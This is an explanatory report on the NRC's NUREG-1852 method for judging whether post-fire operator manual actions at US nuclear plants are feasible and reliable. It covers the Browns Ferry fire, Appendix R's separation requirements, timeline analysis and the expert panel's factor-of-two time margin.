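# Crediting operator manual actions in nuclear plants: showing that they are feasible and reliable

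## Fires, redundant equipment and operator manual actions

An operator manual action, as US nuclear regulators use the term, is something a plant worker does by hand, outside the main control room, to bring a reactor to a safe shutdown state after a fire and keep it there. The worker may pull a fuse, open a breaker or turn a valve's handwheel. Many American plants rely on such actions, some of them in places where the fire regulations call for barriers, distance or automatic fire suppression. Crediting an action means counting on it in the plant's safety case to work when needed. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, an October 2007 report usually called NUREG-1852, describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, judges whether an action deserves credit.

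### Two trains and one fire

Stopping the chain reaction in a reactor takes seconds, but the fuel gives off heat long afterwards because its radioactive fission products keep decaying. If the cooling water boils off and nothing replaces it, the core overheats and is damaged. In hot shutdown, the chain reaction has stopped but the reactor is still hot and needs cooling, so some combination of pumps, valves and instruments must keep working. Each plant's technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its license, define hot shutdown exactly. Cold shutdown comes later, at a lower temperature.

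Because so much depends on that cooling, plants have redundant trains, which are duplicate sets of safety equipment that can each do the job alone. Duplication works well against a seized pump or a burned-out motor, since both trains are unlikely to fail on the same day from unrelated causes. But a single fire can reach both trains wherever their cables pass through the same room or the same hole in a wall. Each train's power and control cables run from the pump through the building to the control room, and the cables of both trains have to end up near the same operators.

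Fire damage to cables can operate equipment as well as disable it. A broken conductor leaves an open circuit, and a conductor that touches a metal cable tray shorts to ground. In both cases the equipment usually just loses power or control. In a hot short, a live conductor touches one that should carry no current, and the stray voltage can act like a command from the control room, closing a valve or starting a pump. Engineers call this spurious operation. A fire can therefore disable a pump it never reached, for instance by closing a valve in the pump's suction line, so a plant has to trace the ordinary, non-safety circuits in a room as well as the safety circuits.

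### The Browns Ferry fire

The American rules on these matters date from one accident. On March 22, 1975, two reactors at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were running at full power, with a third under construction. Workers were using a candle to check for air leaks around cables that passed through the wall between a reactor building and the cable spreading room, which lies directly below the control room of the two running units. According to a chronology in NEI Magazine by Joseph Talbert, a fire protection engineer, the workers found a strong draft, pushed polyurethane foam sheeting into the gap to reduce the draft, tested again, and set the foam alight at about 12:20 pm. They beat at the fire with a flashlight, stuffed rags into the hole and emptied extinguishers at it. The shift engineer heard of the fire fourteen minutes after it started.

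The local fire department arrived at 1:45 pm, but plant staff thought water was too risky and refused to let the firefighters use it until about 7:00. The firefighters then put the fire out in 45 minutes.

The fire burned an area of only about 1,200 square feet, but it damaged some 1,600 cables. Of these, 628 were safety-related, and they belonged to both trains. Lochbaum (2016) reports in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that all of the emergency core cooling systems for Unit 1 and most of those for Unit 2 stopped working. In another account of the fire, *An Electrical Cable Fire at the Quad Cities Nuclear Plant*, Lochbaum (2014) explains that as the insulation burned away, bare cables touched each other or their trays and shorted out. Lights on the control panels gave false indications. The water in Unit 1 fell from about 16 feet above the fuel to about 4 feet before the operators stopped the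 decline. They did so by lowering the reactor's pressure and feeding it through a makeshift arrangement with a condensate booster pump, which is not normally used for emergency cooling. The episode can be used to argue either for or against relying on operators in a fire, but the lesson the NRC drew was about cables.

The NRC, then about three months old, set up a Special Review Group, whose report, *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976), contained more than 50 recommendations. According to the NRC's later *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Special Projects*, the group found "serious design inadequacies" in the plant's fire protection. The central fault was that the cables of the two supposedly independent trains ran too close together. The group recommended a suitable combination of electrical isolation, physical distance, fire barriers and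 sprinklers. It asked for "a balanced approach" that took account of each plant's design, rather than requiring every measure at every plant, and pointed out that regulators had approved Browns Ferry using the knowledge of 1966 to 1972.

Before the fire, the governing rule was a single general criterion from 1971 that required plants to minimize the probability and effect of fires. According to the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), the agency issued guidance in 1976 and 1977, then binding regulations in November 1980, which comprised a new section on fire protection and a detailed supplement, Appendix R. These took effect in February 1981, and the key paragraphs applied to every plant licensed before 1979, regardless of what the NRC had approved there earlier. Utilities had to search existing buildings for rooms containing both trains.

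### What Appendix R accepts

*Appendix R to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations ranks safety functions by how much fire damage each can tolerate. One train of hot shutdown equipment must stay free of fire damage. A single fire may damage both cold shutdown trains, provided the plant can repair one within 72 hours using what it has on site. A fire may also disable systems that serve only to deal with other accidents, such as a large pipe break, on the reasoning that losing them in a fire does not in itself endanger the public. The dispute over manual actions is about the hot shutdown requirement, which is the strictest.

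Paragraph III.G.2 deals with the hard case, in which cables or equipment of both hot-shutdown trains sit in the same fire area outside the primary containment (the sealed structure around the reactor). The plant must then use one of three protections:

- a fire barrier between the trains with a 3-hour rating;
- more than 20 feet of horizontal distance between them, with nothing combustible in the gap, plus fire detectors and an automatic suppression system;
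- a barrier with a 1-hour rating around one train, again with detectors and automatic suppression.

In *Fire Protection Program* (2005), a proposed rule on manual actions, the NRC judged that the 3-hour barrier generally gives the most protection of the three options, because it leaves ample time for people to put out any fire by hand. A 1-hour barrier or 20 feet of separation leaves less time, so those options add detectors and automatic suppression to get water or another suppressant onto the fire promptly. None of the three options depends on an operator going to a valve.

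This list does not include manual actions, and whether the regulations allow them depends on where the cables run. Paragraph III.G.1 generally requires plants to keep one train free of fire damage. In an area that contains only one of the two trains, a fire does not damage the other, and plants may use manual actions there to help meet the requirement. Paragraph III.G.3 covers areas where a plant cannot provide any of the three protections, or where the sprinklers themselves might ruin both trains. The plant must then be able to shut down without depending on that area, either by rerouting and modifying existing systems ("alternative" shutdown) or by building new ones ("dedicated" shutdown), and it must install detection and fixed suppression in the area. Operating that separate system may involve manual actions, which the regulations allow.

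In a III.G.2 area, by contrast, a plant that wants to rely on an operator's action instead of a barrier needs the NRC's approval first, normally as an exemption for plants licensed before 1979. Yet the NRC notes in NUREG-1852 that the actions under all three paragraphs are often identical and need to meet the same goals for feasibility and reliability. An operator might take the same route to close the same valve under III.G.2 and III.G.3, but the plant would need an exemption only under III.G.2. The difference is that under III.G.2 the action replaces a passive wall or an automatic system, each of which has, in the agency's phrase, "relatively high reliability". An operator has to notice the fire and may have to find a way through smoke. The NRC acknowledged in its 2003 rulemaking plan that replacing a rated barrier with human performance can increase risk, perhaps minimally for a simple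 action and significantly for one that turns out not to be feasible.

Appendix R applied to buildings that were already finished, some of which had no room for a wall or 20 feet of clear space, and the NRC granted a large number of exemptions to 60 licensees while it put the rule into effect. Some plants also relied on manual actions without requesting exemptions, in part after Thermo-Lag, a common barrier material, failed to last its rated time. An attempt to add manual actions to III.G.2 as a fourth option was unsuccessful.

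The separation rules remain in force. Plants licensed after 1979 have largely the same requirements in their license conditions. Since 2004, the *Fire protection* section of the Code of Federal Regulations has also allowed any plant to apply to follow NFPA 805, a National Fire Protection Association standard. Under this standard, a plant can justify its fire protection by performance and risk analysis.

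### What counts as a manual action

NUREG-1852 defines operator manual actions as those in which operators manipulate equipment from outside the main control room to achieve and maintain hot shutdown after a fire. The definition excludes repairs, such as splicing a burnt cable, as well as operating switches inside the control room and the steps a crew takes to abandon the control room because of fire. Each action includes diagnosing the need, deciding to act, collecting tools and procedures, traveling to the equipment, doing the work, and checking that it had the desired effect. An action can therefore take twenty minutes even if it involves closing a valve that takes one minute to close.

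In its 2005 proposal, the NRC described manual actions as what a plant needs so that a redundant train "is free of fire damage", which is the language of Appendix R. Two years later, the agency wrote instead of actions needed to help ensure that hot shutdown "can be accomplished". The later wording is more accurate, because an operator who reopens a valve by hand undoes one effect of the fire but doesn't repair the burnt cable to that valve.

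NUREG-1852 covers two kinds of operator manual action, preventive and reactive, which differ in what triggers them. The crew begins a preventive action once it has confirmed and located a fire, without further diagnosis. For example, the procedure for that fire area might send an operator to open the breaker that feeds a motor-operated valve while the valve is still in the right position, so that a later hot short cannot move it. The fire is often the only trigger, and the operator may well act before anything has gone wrong. A reactive action responds to an unwanted change in the plant. If a valve closes spuriously, for example, the control room crew has to notice, work out what has happened from the instruments and the procedure, and send someone to reopen the valve by hand.

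Reactive actions are harder to credit than preventive ones because they depend on the crew noticing the change and interpreting it correctly. At Browns Ferry, the fire that disabled the equipment also made the panel lights give false indications. A preventive action avoids most of that problem, but it requires sending people out to disable equipment that the fire might never have affected.

### Feasible and reliable

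Most of the method depends on distinguishing feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if the plant has shown, by analysis and demonstration, that it can be done within the time available, which runs from the cue for the action to the moment when harm follows if nobody has acted. A feasible action is reliable if different crews can repeat it dependably within that time, under somewhat varying conditions, "with a high success rate". In the NRC's deliberately extreme example, operators who try an action three times and manage it in time once have shown that it is feasible but not that it is reliable, and most people would conclude that it is unreliable.

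The example shows that a good time in a single walk-through proves little more than that the task is possible. The crew on shift during a real fire may be slower or less practiced than the crew in the test, smoke or noise may delay them, and the fire may damage equipment sooner than the analysts assumed. The NRC also wants enough extra time for people to recover from an initial mistake, such as going to the wrong cabinet. The definition gives no figure for a "high success rate", so a reviewer cannot tell from it whether nine successes in ten would be enough or whether an action would need ninety-nine in a hundred.

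### What kind of document NUREG-1852 is

Specialists at the NRC, Sandia National Laboratories and the contractor Science Applications International Corporation prepared NUREG-1852 as a reference for NRC reviewers, who expected many exemption requests after the proposed rule change failed. Plants may use it too, but like other NUREG reports it is not legally binding. Legal requirements for a US reactor exist only in laws, regulations, licenses and orders.

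Its approach is deterministic. The reviewer assumes a fire has occurred in a given area and checks the proposed action against fixed criteria, without estimating how likely the fire is or how often the operators would fail. The criteria come under eleven headings. Two cover whether there is enough time for the action to be feasible and enough extra time for it to be reliable. The common yardstick for the extra time is a factor of two. The other headings cover the environment, the equipment and access to it, indications, communications, portable tools, protective gear, procedures and training, staffing, and a timed demonstration in the plant.

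Most of these headings came from reviews of plant fires and of human reliability analysis, a set of methods for estimating the probability that people fail at a task. The NRC adopted that field's list of factors that make people fail, but not its probabilities. Reviewers and plants may still use the methods, for example to identify fire scenarios they would otherwise miss, but the agency neither requires nor expects them to.

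The effort spent justifying an operator manual action is supposed to match the action's difficulty. The NRC expects a short justification to be enough when the action is simple and there is plenty of time. For complex cases, it reminds licensees that they can instead change the plant's design to comply with Appendix R outright.

A plant can still be out of compliance with the fire regulations when an operator manual action meets every criterion in NUREG-1852. The criteria address whether operators can perform the action reliably and in time, but the regulations also require defense in depth, which means several layers of protection so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them: preventing fires, detecting and putting them out quickly, and preserving safe shutdown if both of those fail. A plant that asks for an exemption therefore also has to account for detection and automatic suppression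 in the area, under separate NRC guidance, because a well-rehearsed action with time to spare does not make up for a lack of sprinklers.

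## Working out the time available and the time required

To get credit for an operator manual action, a plant has to compare the time the action takes with the time available for it. In Appendix A of NUREG-1852, the NRC puts both on one timeline, which runs from the first sign of a fire to the last moment at which the action still helps. Plants don't have to use this format, but the NRC expects such a comparison for every action.

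### Four times on one clock

The timeline has four marks:

- t0, the first indication of a fire, from an alarm, an instrument or an operator on rounds;
- t1, the end of diagnosis, when the crew has confirmed the fire and knows where it is;
- t2, the moment when the action is complete and the control room knows that it has worked;
- t3, the latest moment at which completing the action still allows the plant to reach and keep hot shutdown.

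For an action that the fire itself triggers, the time required is t2 minus t0, and the time available is t3 minus t0. The action is feasible if t2 comes no later than t3. To count as reliable, it must also leave room for a time margin, which covers delays that a demonstration cannot reproduce:

t2 + time margin ≤ t3

One of the NRC's examples concerns power-operated relief valves, which relieve pressure in a reactor's cooling system. A fire could open them when they should stay closed and let coolant escape, so the procedure sends an operator to pull their fuses as soon as the crew has located the fire. Detecting and locating the fire takes 5 minutes. Giving the operator the procedure and instructions takes another minute, and the operator then needs 1 minute to walk to the cabinet, 1 to find and pull the fuses and 1 to report back. The assumed time limit is 20 minutes. On the timeline, t1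 is 5 minutes, t2 is 9 and t3 is 20. The action is feasible, and it passes the full test if the required margin is 11 minutes or less.

The example comes from Appendix B of NUREG-1852, where T1 and T2 are durations of 5 and 4 minutes, for a total of 9 minutes. In this report, t1 and t2 are points in time measured from t0, so t2 already includes the diagnosis.

The clock starts when the fire is detected, so an analyst who calculates the time to cable damage from ignition has to subtract the minutes before detection. If a cable would fail 10 minutes after ignition and the smoke detectors respond after 4, the cable fails 6 minutes after the alarm. Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation's *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions* (2014), an analysis for a plant in Kansas, instead starts the clock at ignition and shows the time before detection as a separate item on the timeline.

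### What counts toward the time required

In the relief valve example, finding and pulling the fuses takes one of the nine minutes, and coordination takes much of the rest. Once the crew has located the fire, the control room staff find the right fire plan and procedure, announce the fire, call out the fire brigade, and contact and instruct the operators who will do the work. Those operators may need radios and protective clothing before they set off, and they report back afterwards. The same few control room staff may also be following the reactor's emergency procedures, which can delay some of these tasks. Plants estimate the times from walkdowns, discussions with staff and judgment, then check them in a timed demonstration.

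Communication alone can add substantially to the time an action requires. Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation studied a possible fire in an auxiliary building corridor that could damage the controls of three steam generator relief valves. The same fire could disable both the radios and the public address system, so the company assumed that the operator would have to walk back to the control room between tasks. Starting from a room next to the control room, operators needed nine minutes for each valve, or 27 minutes for all three. The return walks added another 15 minutes.

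Wolf Creek counted those walks as part of a 26-minute allowance for uncertainty, not as part of the action. This choice doesn't change the total when a plant adds a fixed number of minutes. But if a plant set its margin as a percentage of the time required, moving 15 minutes of walking into the action would also increase the margin.

### Finding the latest safe moment

The latest safe moment, t3, depends on when the fire disables the equipment and how long the plant can then do without it. Analysts work out how long with a thermal-hydraulic analysis, which calculates how heat, water and steam move through the reactor and its cooling systems. They assume the plant loses a function, such as the supply of feedwater to the steam generators, and follow its temperatures, pressures and water levels until it can no longer reach hot shutdown. Adding that interval to the moment of damage gives t3.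 Analysts may use an existing calculation, such as one from the plant's original design, or make a new one.

The time available also depends on what the analyst counts as harm. In its 2005 draft guide on manual actions, the NRC wanted operators to finish before serious equipment damage affected safe shutdown. In NUREG-1852, the limit is the point at which the fire's consequences would prevent hot shutdown. Wolf Creek counted only the time during which the plant's thermal performance did not suffer. Where it had no analysis of thermal performance, the company could use the time that the technical specifications allow the equipment to be out of service.

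Wolf Creek's analysis showed that the three relief valves could stay open or closed for at least 200 minutes without adverse consequences for the reactor. The company allowed 64 minutes of that time: 4 for the smoke detectors to respond, 7 for diagnosis, 27 for the action and 26 for uncertainty. This left 136 minutes. The plant could stay in hot standby, with the reactor shut down and its coolant at 350°F or above, even if nobody touched the valves. Wolf Creek dropped some other actions because the thermal-hydraulic analysis showed that the plant didn't need them.

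The moment of damage is harder to estimate because fires differ so much. A fire may destroy a cabinet almost immediately, or it may grow slowly and damage nothing for some time. Its distance from important cables also varies. Air currents and any combustible materials that workers have brought into the area affect how it grows, and some detectors respond faster than others. The NRC expects the estimate of time available to allow for such differences. A panel of six experts, which the agency convened in 2004 to work out time margins, agreed that the differences belonged in that estimate, so that the margin could deal mainly with what slows people down.

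### Assuming the worst or modeling the fire

The simplest way to allow for these differences is to make a bounding assumption, one pessimistic enough to cover every realistic case. The analyst assumes that the fire destroys everything in the room at once and that detection still comes late. The NRC calls such an assumption "nonmechanistic" because the analyst does not work out how the fire would spread or how long each cable would last. If the action still fits within the time available, the analyst does not need to study the fire in detail. Wolf Creek assumed that all the spurious operations happened at the moment of ignition, although its type of cable does not fail immediately when exposed to fire.

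A best-estimate analysis instead uses a fire model to estimate how much heat the burning object gives off, how much of that heat reaches the cables and how long they survive. The NRC's *Technical Basis Fire Protection Significance Determination Process* (2026), which supports the agency's ratings of how serious fire protection deficiencies are, gives results from simplified models of this kind in tables and charts. These show the time to damage for a cable at a certain distance above or beside the fire, for different types of insulation, and the times at which detectors and sprinklers respond. The agency warns that these tools cannot accurately represent all kinds of fire growth. An action with only three minutes to spare would probably need a more detailed model.

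NUREG-1852 is not entirely consistent about how to estimate the time available. The main text accepts a realistic estimate, as long as it accounts for how fires vary. Appendix A asks for the most conservative value, which is usually the shortest. The stricter wording reflects the greater danger of overestimating the time, which may lead a plant to rely on an action that comes too late. Underestimating it may only lead the plant to build a wall it didn't need. Since Appendix A is an optional illustration, a plant can follow the main text, but it then has to defend its fire model.

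If a bounding estimate of the time available is shorter than the time required, the plant may argue that the shortfall comes from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It has to explain how each assumption shortens the estimate and why more realistic ones would clearly give enough time. If the effect is hard to judge, the plant may have to do further calculations.

Suppose a plant can do without a pump for 15 minutes, and an operator who sets out at the alarm needs 20 minutes to start it by hand. If the analyst assumes that the fire disables the pump at the moment of the alarm, t3 is 15 minutes and the action is 5 minutes too late. If a fire model shows that the pump's cables would survive for at least 8 minutes after the alarm, t3 becomes 23 minutes and the action is feasible, with 3 minutes to spare.

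Once a plant has relied on its conservative assumptions, it cannot count them again as an allowance for smoke or a slower crew. In its replies to comments on the draft of NUREG-1852, the NRC explained that the more uncertainty a plant covers in its time estimates and its demonstration, the less extra time it has to add. A plant with a very conservative estimate of the time available and a demonstration close to real fire conditions might be able to justify adding little or no further margin.

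The plant can also change the action. It might send two people instead of one, store the tools beside the valve or choose another route, and then time the action again. If none of this works, it has to protect the equipment another way, such as with a fire barrier.

The BWR Owners' Group, which represents companies that run boiling-water reactors, objected that the need for a manual action often results from conservative assumptions about how fires start, spread and damage circuits. It argued that adding the demands of NUREG-1852 to those assumptions made the criteria very difficult to apply. The NRC answered that the uncertainties are real and that a deterministic rule, which does not rank actions by their importance to risk, has to cover every action a plant may need.

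The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, made a similar complaint and also objected to using estimated fire damage and detector response times in a deterministic method. The NRC replied that NUREG-1852 changed no regulatory requirements, which did not really answer the objection about modeling. The two industry complaints are hard to satisfy together, since a fire model is one of the main ways a plant can replace a pessimistic assumption with a realistic one.

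### When the fire acts first

The unwanted change that triggers a reactive action could come before the crew has located the fire, or much later. The analyst therefore looks for the moment of damage that would leave the operators the least time, and measures the time available from that moment.

In a second version of the relief valve example, the crew waits for signs that the valves have opened before sending anyone to pull the fuses. The crew locates the fire at minute 5, and the valves open at minute 7. Recognizing the problem and contacting an operator takes 1.5 minutes, and reaching the cabinet, pulling the fuses and confirming the result takes another 3, so t2 is minute 11.5. The plant has to compare the 4.5 minutes after the valves open with the time it can tolerate open valves. The 5 minutes spent locating the fire matter only if the valves open during them, because the crew would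 then have to deal with both problems at once. The reactive response takes less time than the 9-minute preventive one, but coolant escapes throughout it.

A fire model is less helpful for a reactive action. If the cables last 8 minutes longer, the fault occurs 8 minutes later, but so does the operators' cue to act. The margin between the time available and the time required changes only if, by then, the plant can tolerate the fault for longer or the crew is less busy.

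Fire damage is often most serious when it happens early. For example, losing feedwater soon after the reactor shuts down is generally worse than losing it after a period of successful cooling, because the fuel gives off less heat as time passes. Emergency diesel generators can be an exception. If the fire cuts off a diesel's cooling water before the diesel is needed, operators can prevent damage by keeping it off until the water is back. If the diesel is already running under load, it could fail within 3 minutes of losing the water. An analyst who assumed that everything failed at the start of the fire would therefore miss the worst case for the diesel.

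A related problem with preventive actions is that the fire may damage the equipment before the operator arrives. The expert panel thought it was probably impossible to guarantee that any particular preventive action would always come before the damage. Where the damage could reasonably come first, the time required has to include checking the equipment's position and correcting it by hand. Otherwise an operator might cut the power to a valve that had already moved, and so leave it in the wrong position. Allowing for this reduces the time margin, because the extra steps make t2 later and the early damage can make t3 earlier.

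### Several actions and several deadlines

When a fire requires several actions, the total time depends on who does each one and which must come first. If one operator does two tasks, the total includes both task times and the walk between them. If two operators work independently, the total is the time until the later one finishes. If one operator's task depends on another's, the second operator may arrive early and have to wait. A task can start once its operator is in place and every task it depends on is complete, and t2 is the moment when the last task ends.

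One t2 and one t3 are enough if all the actions share a deadline. Otherwise each action needs its own deadline and possibly its own margin, and the plant has to pass the test for each action. The order of the actions can then determine whether the plant passes. Suppose one operator has to close valve A, which takes 6 minutes, by minute 10, and valve B, which takes 5 minutes, by minute 20. If the operator closes A first, A is closed at minute 6 and B at minute 11, so both are in time. If the operator closes B first, A is not closed until minute 11, a minute late. The work takes 11 minutes in either order, so a plant that compared only the total with the later deadline would miss the failure.

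A plant can draw a separate timeline for each fire or a single one that covers a range of fires. A single timeline is simpler to maintain, but it makes it harder to show that operators have enough time, because it has to combine the longest route with the earliest deadline even if no single fire would cause both.

### The component cooling water example

The expert panel's most detailed example concerns the component cooling water system, which carries heat away from other plant equipment. The system has two trains, A and B, and train A is running when a fire starts. The fire could disable all of train A and move train B's valves, but it cannot damage train B's pump. The procedure is to switch to train B and keep the fire from interfering with it.

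Two equipment operators do the work outside the control room. Operator 1 goes to the East Switchgear Room, which contains the breakers for train B's valves, and operator 2 goes to train B's cooling water room. The base times below are in minutes from t0 and exclude any time the experts added for the difficulties of a real fire.

| Step | Work | Minutes | Ends at, all steps in series | Ends at, steps 6 and 7 together |
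|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The crew detects and locates the fire | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Both operators reach the control room and get the procedure and instructions | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | Both operators go to their positions and call in by radio | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | The control room starts train B, shuts down train A and tells operator 1 to go ahead | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 | Operator 1 pulls three breakers, and the control room checks train B and clears operator 2 to act | 3 | 16 | 16 |
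| 6 | Operator 2 closes the valve that connects the two trains and reports | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 7 | Operator 1 goes to the West Switchgear Room, opens the breaker of train A's pump and reports | 3 | 23 | 19 |
| 8 | The control room checks the whole arrangement and releases the operators | 1 | 24 | 21 |

The first five steps must be done in order. The operators need to know where the fire is before they can get the right instructions, and the control room staff wait for them to call in before switching trains. Operator 1 must not pull the breakers until train B is working, because the control room staff can't move those valves once they have lost power. The two operators' walks in step 3 overlap, and the 4 minutes cover both.

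Steps 6 and 7 can also overlap. In the NRC's description, operator 1 walks to the West Switchgear Room while operator 2 closes the connecting valve, but the NRC's total of 24 minutes counts the two steps sequentially. If they overlap as described, the control room can begin its final check at minute 20, and t2 is 21 minutes, 3 minutes less than the published total.

A third operator, posted in the West Switchgear Room in advance, would not shorten the sequence. Step 7 already ends a minute before step 6, so the final check has to wait for operator 2. To reach t2 sooner, the plant would have to shorten the valve work in step 6, the final check or one of the first five steps.

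The example does not give t3, the latest safe moment, so it does not show whether the action is feasible. If the steps are done one after another, t3 would have to be minute 24 or later for the action to be feasible, without any added margin.

In a harder version, operator 1 finds that the fire has already closed three of train B's valves. Operator 1 has to go to the valves, reopen them, restore the flow and report to the control room. This adds 12 minutes to step 5, which ends at minute 28 instead of 16, and step 6 ends at minute 32. The NRC gives 32 minutes as the total because the panel was short of time and left out steps 7 and 8. With those steps included, the sequence takes 36 minutes in series, or 33 if steps 6 and 7 overlap.

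The text assigns the job of reopening valves to operator 1 alone, but a table in the same appendix assigns it to both operators. If operator 1 does it alone, all 12 extra minutes delay the end of the sequence, because operator 1 can't go to the West Switchgear Room while doing it, and operator 2 can't close the connecting valve until train B works again. Giving the whole job to operator 2 wouldn't shorten the sequence, since closing the connecting valve would still have to wait. Sharing the job might shorten it, because operator 2 is already in train B's cooling water room.

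The closed valves also create a separate deadline. The control room shuts down train A by minute 13, after checking that train B is running properly. If train B's valves close just after that, neither train supplies cooling until minute 28, unless the crew can bring train A back. The plant would then have to tolerate 15 minutes without component cooling water, regardless of the deadline for the whole sequence. If the valves close earlier, the control room should notice in step 4 that train B is not working, before it shuts down train A. The worst time for the valves to close is therefore around minute 13, and an analyst who assumed they closed at minute 0 would miss it.

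## Extra time for uncertainty and the factor of two

The base times in the cooling water example assume that there is no fire. In a real fire the same steps would probably take longer, by an amount that nobody has measured. The best-known allowance is a factor of two, meaning that an action that takes 15 minutes in the demonstration should still succeed if it takes 30. Six experts settled on that figure in 2004 after four days of meetings, although their individual answers varied considerably.

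### Three sources of uncertainty

The NRC sorts the uncertainties into three groups, and the experts used these as a checklist.

The largest group of uncertainties involves conditions that a demonstration can't reproduce. In a real fire, there may be smoke in the corridors, water on the floor and fire hoses across the route, and alarms and shouting may make the radio hard to hear. A door may be locked or a handwheel stiff for reasons unrelated to the fire. If fire damage to equipment makes radiation a concern, the operator has to stop and put on protective clothing. During a demonstration, operators also can't close a valve that the running reactor needs, so they talk through the job instead. And a demonstration starts from one place and follows one route, but in a real fire the operator might be on the far side of the plant, doing maintenance work that has to be made safe first.

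Fires and plant conditions also vary, which mainly affects the time available.

The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between people and between crews. Operators differ in strength and memory. Some dislike working in a face mask, and some are frightened by a nearby fire even when it poses no danger to them. Crews differ in how well they work together. The NRC doesn't assume that these differences cause long delays among trained staff, but it expects the plant to check this for the job in question.

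### The search for data

In January 2004, NRC staff and contractors agreed to use extra time as a stand-in for high reliability. A database search then found no usable measurements to base the extra time on. The nearest candidate was ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American Nuclear Society standard on response times for safety-related operator actions. The NRC judged that the standard's data on manual actions were limited and too broad, that its times were probably too conservative for most fire actions, and that it lacked a clear technical basis for this purpose.

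The other evidence compared people's guesses with more realistic times. In an extreme case, people expected to need 30 minutes to align, start and control a whole train of an injection system, which pumps water into the reactor, but a fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90. Swain and Guttman's 1983 handbook of human reliability analysis warned that such guesses are often too low, and that an error of a factor of two would not be surprising. In 2003, the Nuclear Energy Institute published guidance on which fire scenarios analysts could dismiss as unimportant. If less than an hour was available, analysts were to keep any scenario in which the action was estimated to take more than half of that time. In effect, the guidance treated twice the estimated time as comfortable.

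None of this shows how much extra time to add to a demonstration, because a demonstration already corrects a bad guess. But the search results were on the agenda of the first meeting, so the experts had probably seen the factor of two before making their own estimates.

### Six experts and two meetings

Five of the six experts worked for the NRC. They were a regional team leader with long experience as an inspector, a risk engineer who had been a senior reactor operator, an adviser on probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering psychologist, and an operations engineer who had spent 20 years as an inspector. The sixth ran a contracting firm and specialized in fire and flood risk. None of them worked at a nuclear plant at the time.

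The experts met in Rockville, Maryland, on April 1 and 2 and again on May 4 and 5, 2004. According to slides that set out the plan, the NRC wanted the results in a draft guide by June. The aim was a margin that would give "high confidence of a low probability of failure", although the experts thought it impractical to attach numbers to that phrase.

For each case, the facilitators described the fire, the action and the demonstrated times. Each expert then privately estimated how much time to add. The group reviewed all the estimates, and the experts explained their reasons. In doing so, they identified delays that some had overlooked and delays that some had wrongly counted. Each expert could then privately revise their estimate. The facilitators had planned to combine the final estimates statistically if possible, but decided there were too few for a strict analysis.

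This method, in which people state a number directly, is called direct numerical estimation. In an earlier evaluation, the NRC had compared it with another technique for estimating the probability of human error and found that it was easier to use and gave better results. The experts' judgments were consistent, but nobody had records of how often the errors actually happened, so the NRC could not tell whether the judgments predicted them. The 2004 panel, which estimated times in minutes, also had no records to check its estimates against.

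### The relief valve cases

The first case was the preventive action on the power-operated relief valves, with a demonstrated time of 9 minutes and 20 minutes available.

| Expert | Minutes added, first estimate | Minutes added, revised | Revised total (minutes) | Revised factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 10 | 19 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 19 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 21 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 9 | 18 | 2.0 |
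| 5 | 30 | 18 | 27 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 19 | 2.1 |

The experts' first estimates ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 4.3. One expert thought the job might take 10 minutes in a real fire, and another thought it might take 39. After the discussion, the factors ranged from 2 to 3, and three experts who had first estimated 23, 6 and 1 extra minutes all settled on 10.

It is hard to know how much of this agreement came from better information. The experts also changed what they were estimating in the second round, when they paid more attention to plant conditions and differences between people. In NUREG-1852, the NRC warns that panels seeking consensus can lose minority views and a dominant member can have too much influence.

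The NRC concluded that the panel was converging on a factor of about two. Doubling 9 minutes gives 18, which is less than the 20 minutes available, so the NRC considered the action reliable. But 18 minutes is the lowest of the experts' six revised totals. Experts 3 and 5 ended at 21 and 27 minutes, so by their estimates the operator could arrive too late. Even the average of the six is 20.5 minutes, so a plant that used it would have failed the action by half a minute, whereas the rounded factor leaves two minutes to spare. However, the NRC presented the case as an exercise to help the experts think about margins, and the panel did not fix its final number until the second meeting.

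The second case was the reactive version, which takes 4.5 minutes from when the valves open. The panel reached this case at the end of its second day and had to hurry, so nobody revised an estimate. Three experts added 7.5 minutes and one added 8.5, which gives factors of 2.7 and 2.9. Expert 5 added 25 minutes, a factor of 6.6. Expert 1 added 13 minutes but counted from when the fire was detected, so the base is 11.5 minutes and the factor is 2.1. Other experts may also have included some time for locating the fire, which the facilitators could not always separate out.

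Based on these results, the NRC thought reactive actions might need a larger margin than preventive ones. The factors for reactive actions are higher, but much of the difference may come from the base times they multiply. The 9-minute base for the preventive case includes 5 minutes for detecting and locating the fire, which the 4.5-minute base for the reactive case leaves out. The experts added a median of 8 minutes to the reactive action, slightly less than the median of 10 minutes in the revised preventive estimates.

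### The cooling water cases

At the second meeting, the panel considered the longer task of switching the component cooling water system from one train to the other. Its base time was 24 minutes, with all steps performed in series. The experts estimated a new total time for each step, and none of them added time to the 5 minutes for detecting and locating the fire. They disagreed most about the valve that connects the two trains. Closing it took 4 minutes in the assumed demonstration, and the experts' estimates for a real fire ranged from 5 to 14 minutes.

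The table sets the experts' totals beside their answers for the reactive relief valve case.

| Expert | Reactive relief valves, minutes added | Reactive relief valves, factor | Cooling water, total minutes | Cooling water, factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 2.1 | 35 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 30 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 34 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 46 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 25 | 6.6 | 33 | 1.38 |
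| 6 | 8.5 | 2.9 | 28 | 1.17 |

The NRC gives the range for the cooling water case as 1.25 to about 2, with an average of about 1.5. Dividing the totals by 24 gives 1.17 to 1.92, with an average of 1.43. All three of the NRC's figures are slightly higher than these, and its lowest factor comes from the second-lowest expert's estimate.

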